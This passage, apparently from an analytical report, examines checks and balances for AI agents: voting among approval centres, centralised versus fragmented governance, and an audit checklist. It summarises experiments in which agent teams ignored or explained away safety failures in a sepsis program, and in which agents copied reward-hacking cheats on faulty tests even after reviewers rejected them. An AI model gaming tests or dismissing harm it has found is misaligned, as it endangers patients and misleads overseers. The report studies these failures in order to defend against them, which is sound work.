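If all three centres must approve, a harmful action passes only when every centre misses it, which happens 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the time. If any one approval is enough, the action fails only when every centre blocks it (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51.2%), so 48.8% pass. One centre alone would let through 20% of harmful actions, so requiring all three approvals cuts that share to a twenty-fifth, while requiring only one of the three more than doubles it.

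When an agent that one marketplace refuses can try the next, any one approval is enough for it to act. Nobody would set up this rule deliberately, but it arises by accident. With ten such marketplaces, 89% of harmful actions would eventually succeed.

Requiring every centre to approve an action prevents more harm but also blocks more legitimate actions. Suppose 100 of 10,000 actions are harmful, and a single centre would let through 20 of those and refuse 495 legitimate actions. Three centres that must all agree would let through about one harmful action but refuse 1,412 legitimate ones. That is roughly 48 extra refusals for each additional harm prevented, which may be acceptable for transfers of people's savings but not for orders of printer paper. A two-out-of-three vote does better than a single centre on both counts, but it only works if all three can judge the same thing, and a bank,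 for example, usually can't tell whether a credential is genuine.

All these benefits disappear if the centres always make the same mistakes, because 20% of harmful actions then pass whatever the voting rule. Even if the three centres rely on one fraud score for only a tenth of all actions and judge the rest independently, 2.7% of harmful actions pass when all must approve, more than three times the 0.8% that pass when they judge every action independently. If they share the score for half of all actions, 10.4% pass.

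### One institution or many

Scholars of international relations were debating how many institutions should govern AI before agents were in wide use. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) asked whether one international organisation should do it, and compared trade, which the World Trade Organization (WTO) largely oversees, with the environment, where hundreds of agreements overlap.

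A good example of harmful fragmentation is the conflict between protecting the ozone layer and limiting climate change. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, encouraged companies to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. No institution had the authority to reconcile the two goals, and governments took almost three decades to amend the treaty.

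A central body can prevent such contradictions, but it can also discourage useful rules outside its own field. For example, negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with WTO rules. Cihon and colleagues present this as evidence of how influential a central institution can be.

The other arguments concern speed, capture, participation and forum shopping, which means choosing the institution most likely to give the answer one wants.

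**Speed** is one reason to prefer several smaller institutions. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. In the round of talks that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. The later talks also covered more subjects, so the number of parties explains only part of the delay. But a small group of like-minded countries can often act while a global body is still negotiating its membership.

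An industry can capture its regulators, or gain control of them, whether there is one central body or many. Lobbyists can concentrate on a single body, but when there are many, a large company can afford to send people to every meeting, unlike a small charity.

The main argument about **participation** also concerns that expense. Poorer countries and civil society groups struggle to follow many separate negotiations, so fragmentation can exclude them even when the rules allow them to attend. A single institution is cheaper to attend, but it may have to weaken its rules to attract powerful members. For example, negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement accepted few legal obligations so that the United States could join without a Senate vote.

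Forum shopping has both weakened and strengthened rules. Rich countries moved negotiations on intellectual property from a UN trade body to a specialist agency and then to the WTO, over the protests of developing countries. But campaigners against landmines left stalled negotiations and won a ban through a new treaty. That treaty added a rule for the countries that joined, whereas an agent that changes marketplaces usually escapes the first marketplace's rules. A designer can therefore welcome new institutions that add protections while stopping agents from using them to avoid existing protections.

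Cihon and colleagues also pointed out that a decentralised system fails completely only if all its institutions fail at once, while a centralised one fails if its single institution does. But ten institutions that depend on the same information may well fail at once. Cihon and colleagues concluded that a well-designed central body could be beneficial but that a bad one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation", because it might block better efforts for years. For now, they recommended watching whether the existing institutions contradict each other, work together and fill new gaps.

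### What later writers added

The number of institutions has since grown. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, cite a survey by Geith and colleagues of more than a hundred bodies that govern AI. The survey found that these bodies are concentrated in Europe, with no hierarchy and little division of labour among them.

In July 2025, China proposed WAICO, an organisation with headquarters in Shanghai. Under the plan, WAICO would admit any sovereign state and put economic development first, while most Western-led bodies select members by shared values and focus on rights and safety. Guey and colleagues describe this as competitive regime creation, in which dissatisfied states build a new institution to contest the rules of existing ones. In June 2026, WAICO had only one of the five features, such as a budget and voting rules,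 that they used to measure how developed an institution is. But if it succeeds, the world may have two bodies that each aim to be the central one, and countries could choose between them.

Other writers think many institutions can work well if someone connects them. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) argues that a distributed network may suit AI better than a hierarchy, and draws on Elinor Ostrom's studies of water and fisheries. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) reports a discussion in which officials and researchers broadly agreed that the growing number of rules is not a problem in itself. Some were more concerned about the effort of reconciling overlapping requirements, which is hardest on small organisations and public bodies. They suggested publishing maps that show a company which requirements it has already met by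 following another framework.

One participant also distinguished interoperability from compatibility. Software from two countries has to be interoperable, so that both systems process a refund request the same way. The countries' laws only have to be compatible, so they can grant different refund rights as long as a merchant can obey both. If officials confuse the two, they may present a political choice as a technical necessity. The participants warned that harmonising laws can reduce them to the weakest version everyone will accept.

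Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, objects that institutional design cannot be separated from power. The essay reviews a later book by Maas, who co-wrote the 2020 paper, and criticises how often the book relies on what "we" should do. States can still control markets and infrastructure, but a few companies decide which advanced systems to build, how quickly and with what safeguards. Neither group necessarily wants to use its power for a common purpose. Chesterman also cites a 2024 UN estimate that only seven countries had joined all seven of the most important AI initiatives, while a hundred had joined none.

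This objection applies to any diagram of checks and balances. A marketplace may have the formal power to refuse an AI company's agents, but it will hesitate if half its sales come through them. Evaluators should therefore look for cases in which a centre has refused a powerful participant, and examine what happened to the centre afterwards.

### Designs that separate powers

Some researchers would build the checks into the system from the start. Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, propose an economy in which agents make the rules for each job, software carries them out and people judge disputes. It works in three stages:

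1. In the legislative stage, at least five agents sponsor a plan for dividing a job into tasks. The agents discuss it and rank the options, and the vote counts only if 60% take part. Software checks the winning plan against limits that people have set, then turns it into a smart contract.
2. In the execution stage, agents bid for the tasks. The agent that does a task must submit a fingerprint of its work record before anyone evaluates the result, so it cannot alter the record afterwards. Two scoring systems look for unusual behaviour and can freeze the task.
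3. In the judicial stage, a panel of at least five people can freeze agents, change the basic rules or penalise an agent's owner, whose identity is on record.

Agents also deposit money that their owners lose if someone catches them cheating. The deposit deters an agent only if this condition holds:

chance of detection × deposit × share forfeited > gain from cheating

For example, if an agent would forfeit a $1,000 deposit when caught cheating and has a 30% chance of being caught, its expected loss is $300, so cheating pays whenever it would gain more than that. Deposits therefore have to grow with the value of the jobs, which may exclude small owners.

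The separation is less complete than the three stages suggest. Four "clerk" agents register members, run discussions, prepare evidence and draft contracts, and Ruan and Zhang assume they can be trusted. If the clerk that prepares the evidence is faulty, it could mislead every voter. Ruan and Zhang also acknowledge that verifiers based on the same language model would make nearly the same errors. They recommend using several suppliers, which only partly solves the problem. The design has no defence if most agents are hostile and the human panel also fails.

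Ruan and Zhang reported no results from their main experiment, which was still in progress. They had run only small pilot studies with mock contracts. They planned to compare four arrangements, from no rules to all three branches, with 200 agents and ten runs of each. Fixed decision rules would stand in for the human judges, so even a successful experiment would leave the human branch untested. Under the default settings, the system's treasury would pay out $98,700 a month but take in only $51,000. A related paper, *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, would extend the same three-branch separation from a single company to an internet-wide society of agents, which seems premature without results from the main experiment.

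Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, apply the separation of powers to society as a whole. They argue that some AI systems now influence people so much that governance should treat these systems as a fourth actor, alongside the people, the state and businesses. Their argument is based on what the systems do and does not depend on whether they are conscious or deserve legal rights. Each actor can hold five kinds of power: over money, information, public narratives, recognised authority and physical force.

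The proposal follows James Madison, who helped design the US constitution to balance central and local power. Central institutions would investigate AI systems, with the power to demand evidence, and would ban AI from some decisions, such as criminal sentencing. Local communities could refuse to let an AI system operate in their area. An AI system's authority to make decisions would expire unless somebody renewed it. Expiry dates are the most useful of these ideas for agents, because a forgotten permission would lapse by itself.

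Local vetoes are more harmful, because a service that crosses several areas needs approval from all of them. If a delivery agent's route crosses 20 towns and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly refusing it, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues recognise the danger of "governance theater", in which committees multiply but decisions stall, and want central bodies to be small and powerful.

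Treating AI as a separate actor could also distract from the company that trained or deployed it, which can pay compensation and change the system. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues leave accountability to later work. Their proposal is purely conceptual, and they list case studies and simulations among the next steps.

The simulated market in Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' study, where automatic penalties greatly reduced collusion, is still the closest thing to a test of these designs. But it had no agents that write laws or people who hear appeals.

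### Two experiments on adding more checkers

The arithmetic assumed that adding a second or third checker doesn't change how the first behaves. Two experiments from November 2026 give reasons to doubt this.

#### When everyone leaves safety to someone else

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. It could not do both, because treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500. Catching 95% of the 28 sepsis cases in a test group of 100 meant treating at least 27 patients, which would bring the average cost to at least $1,445. The experiment therefore measured which goal the agents sacrificed.

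In some runs one agent did all the work, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents based on the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower when a team built the program than when one agent did. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap was only about one point. But when the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. A company therefore can't infer from one task how safely a team will do another.

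Reviews did not reliably help, whether each programmer had its own reviewer, the programmers reviewed each other or the manager reviewed everything. Telling reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system did not reliably help either.

The main reason seems to be diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less to prevent harm because others could also act. Team members focused on their own parts of the program and were less likely than a single agent to run the finished program on real data, so they were less likely to notice that it missed patients. When they did notice, they more often ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to someone else.

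Averaged across models, single agents scored 24 percentage points higher than teams in the sepsis task. The gap fell to four points when Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for whether anyone had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it. These three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap, though this does not prove that they caused it. In the news task, they consistently explained the gap for only one model.

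The remedies provide better evidence. The most reliable one combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, a programmer agent responsible for the whole system and free to change any part of it. This brought teams on the sepsis task back to the level of single agents. It also worked for most models on the news task, but Claude Opus 4.6 teams remained eight points behind single agents. The specification alone made agents more cautious but did not lead them to test more.

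The same effect could cancel the benefit of having three centres. Suppose each centre relaxes because it knows about the other two, and blocks only 40% of harmful actions instead of 80%. If all three must approve an action, 21.6% of harmful actions still pass (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), slightly more than the 20% that a single careful centre would allow.

#### When a rejected cheat still spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied how cheating spreads between agents, in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. An agent could pass the test only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

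When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' code and see whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Vaid then added an AI reviewer, which approved only one of 172 cheats. Yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record went on to cheat, even though the cheat they saw was nearly always marked as rejected. In another experiment, a note that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

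There are two likely reasons. Agents treated acceptance as permission, and many cited it in their written reasoning. They could also learn from the record how to pass a test that no honest solution could pass, and rejecting the cheat did not remove that information.

Warnings worked better when they came early. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. That number fell to 12 after an honest agent posted a warning about the faulty test, and to two after a second warning. But once the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

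Cheating also spread in networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The choice of model mattered too. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that, in a different study, an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than a GPT model did, so one good result doesn't show that a model is safe in every setting.

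A check affects what agents try next, as well as what gets through. Suppose agents attempt five harmful actions in every thousand and a centre blocks 80% of them, so one succeeds. If the centre publishes each rejected attempt and harmful attempts rise to 30 in every thousand, six will succeed, even though the centre still blocks 80%.

### How far these results apply to institutions

The findings apply most directly to institutions that use agents as checkers. A marketplace that splits seller screening among nine agents is set up almost the same way as the sepsis teams. The marketplace should make one agent or employee responsible for the whole result, and compare the team with a single agent before adopting it.

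The experiments suggest possibilities to investigate in institutions run by people. Srinivasan and colleagues cite research on bystanders who fail to help in an emergency and on the decisions that led to the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Vaid cites research showing that people break rules more readily after seeing others do so with approval. Given this research, diffusion of responsibility in a group of banks and marketplaces would not be surprising, but an experiment with software can't show how strong it would be.

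Institutions also have incentives that the agents lacked. A bank that misses fraud can lose money, customers and its licence, which gives it a reason to stay alert. It can also lose money by being strict, so it may prefer to let another institution refuse the customer. The agents all worked towards the same goals and had no such conflict.

The remedy is harder to copy when no single authority runs the bank, the marketplace and the credential issuer. The three institutions could still agree to let one of them test the whole purchase, from the first instruction to the refund, and pause it if the test fails. This would centralise only testing and the power to pause, leaving fees, membership and disputes with separate institutions.

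Vaid's results suggest that institutions should be careful about how they share information about incidents. All the experiments used programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, so they don't show how often such cheating would start on its own in a market. But an institution loses little by keeping the details of a successful trick out of records that working agents read. It can send those details to investigators and monitoring systems, and tell the agents only which action is forbidden and how to report a fault.

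### An audit in five questions

The audit starts from a table of who holds which powers over one kind of transaction.

| Question | Sign of failure | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Does someone hold every power? | A power has no holder, or each centre names another one | Make one centre responsible, with authority to act alone |
| Can an agent shop for the laxest centre? | A request that one centre refuses succeeds unchanged at another | Set a minimum rule for every centre, and share the reasons for refusals |
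| Do the centres share a model or supplier? | They miss the same test cases far more often than chance would predict | Move one check to another kind of system, such as fixed rules or a trained person |
| Who settles conflicts? | Two centres give orders that nobody can obey together, and neither has to yield | Choose a decision-maker in advance, and a default until the decision |
| How long does a stop take? | An agent can do unacceptable damage before its last copy stops | Shorten the slowest step, or lower the agent's limits |

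For the first question, the auditor should ask each centre separately who would act. If the bank names the marketplace and the marketplace names the bank, neither is taking responsibility. Running a test order through the whole process can reveal gaps that examining each centre alone would miss. The auditor should repeat the test whenever a new payment method or protocol is introduced, because powers that covered the old one may not cover the new one.

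The auditor can test for shopping by sending every centre the same request, such as an order above the agent's spending limit. If the three centres from the first example automatically copied each other's refusals to prevent shopping, wrongful refusals would rise from 5% to 14.3%. It is safer to share the reason for a refusal and let the next centre check it, and to give the agent's principal a quick way to appeal.

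For the third question, suppose the auditor sends three centres the same 1,000 harmful test actions and each misses 200. If their errors are independent, about eight actions should get past all three. If all three miss the same 100, they probably share a model, a data source or a blind spot. Before blaming a supplier, the auditor should check whether those cases were just hard. The auditor should also ask what each centre does when a shared supplier is offline, because centres that approve everything during an outage provide no check.

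The easiest way to find conflicts is to work through a difficult case. After an incident, for example, a court may order a company to keep its agent's records while a privacy regulator orders it to delete them. The company could lock the records until someone decides which order applies, which would preserve the evidence and prevent further use. The right default until a conflict is resolved depends on the action. Waiting is usually sensible before an irreversible payment to a stranger, but it could do harm if the payment is for someone's medicine.

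Only a drill can answer the last question. It should run from the first warning until every copy of the agent has stopped. Suppose the warning takes ten minutes to reach the right person, finding the agent's owner takes four hours, and revoking its credentials takes five minutes. An agent that spends $20 a minute would spend $5,100 in that time. Revoking credentials in one minute instead of five would save only $80, but a registry that identified the owner within ten minutes would reduce the loss to $500. If the centres cannot speed up the search and can accept a loss of at most $1,000, they should limit the agent to just under $4 a minute.
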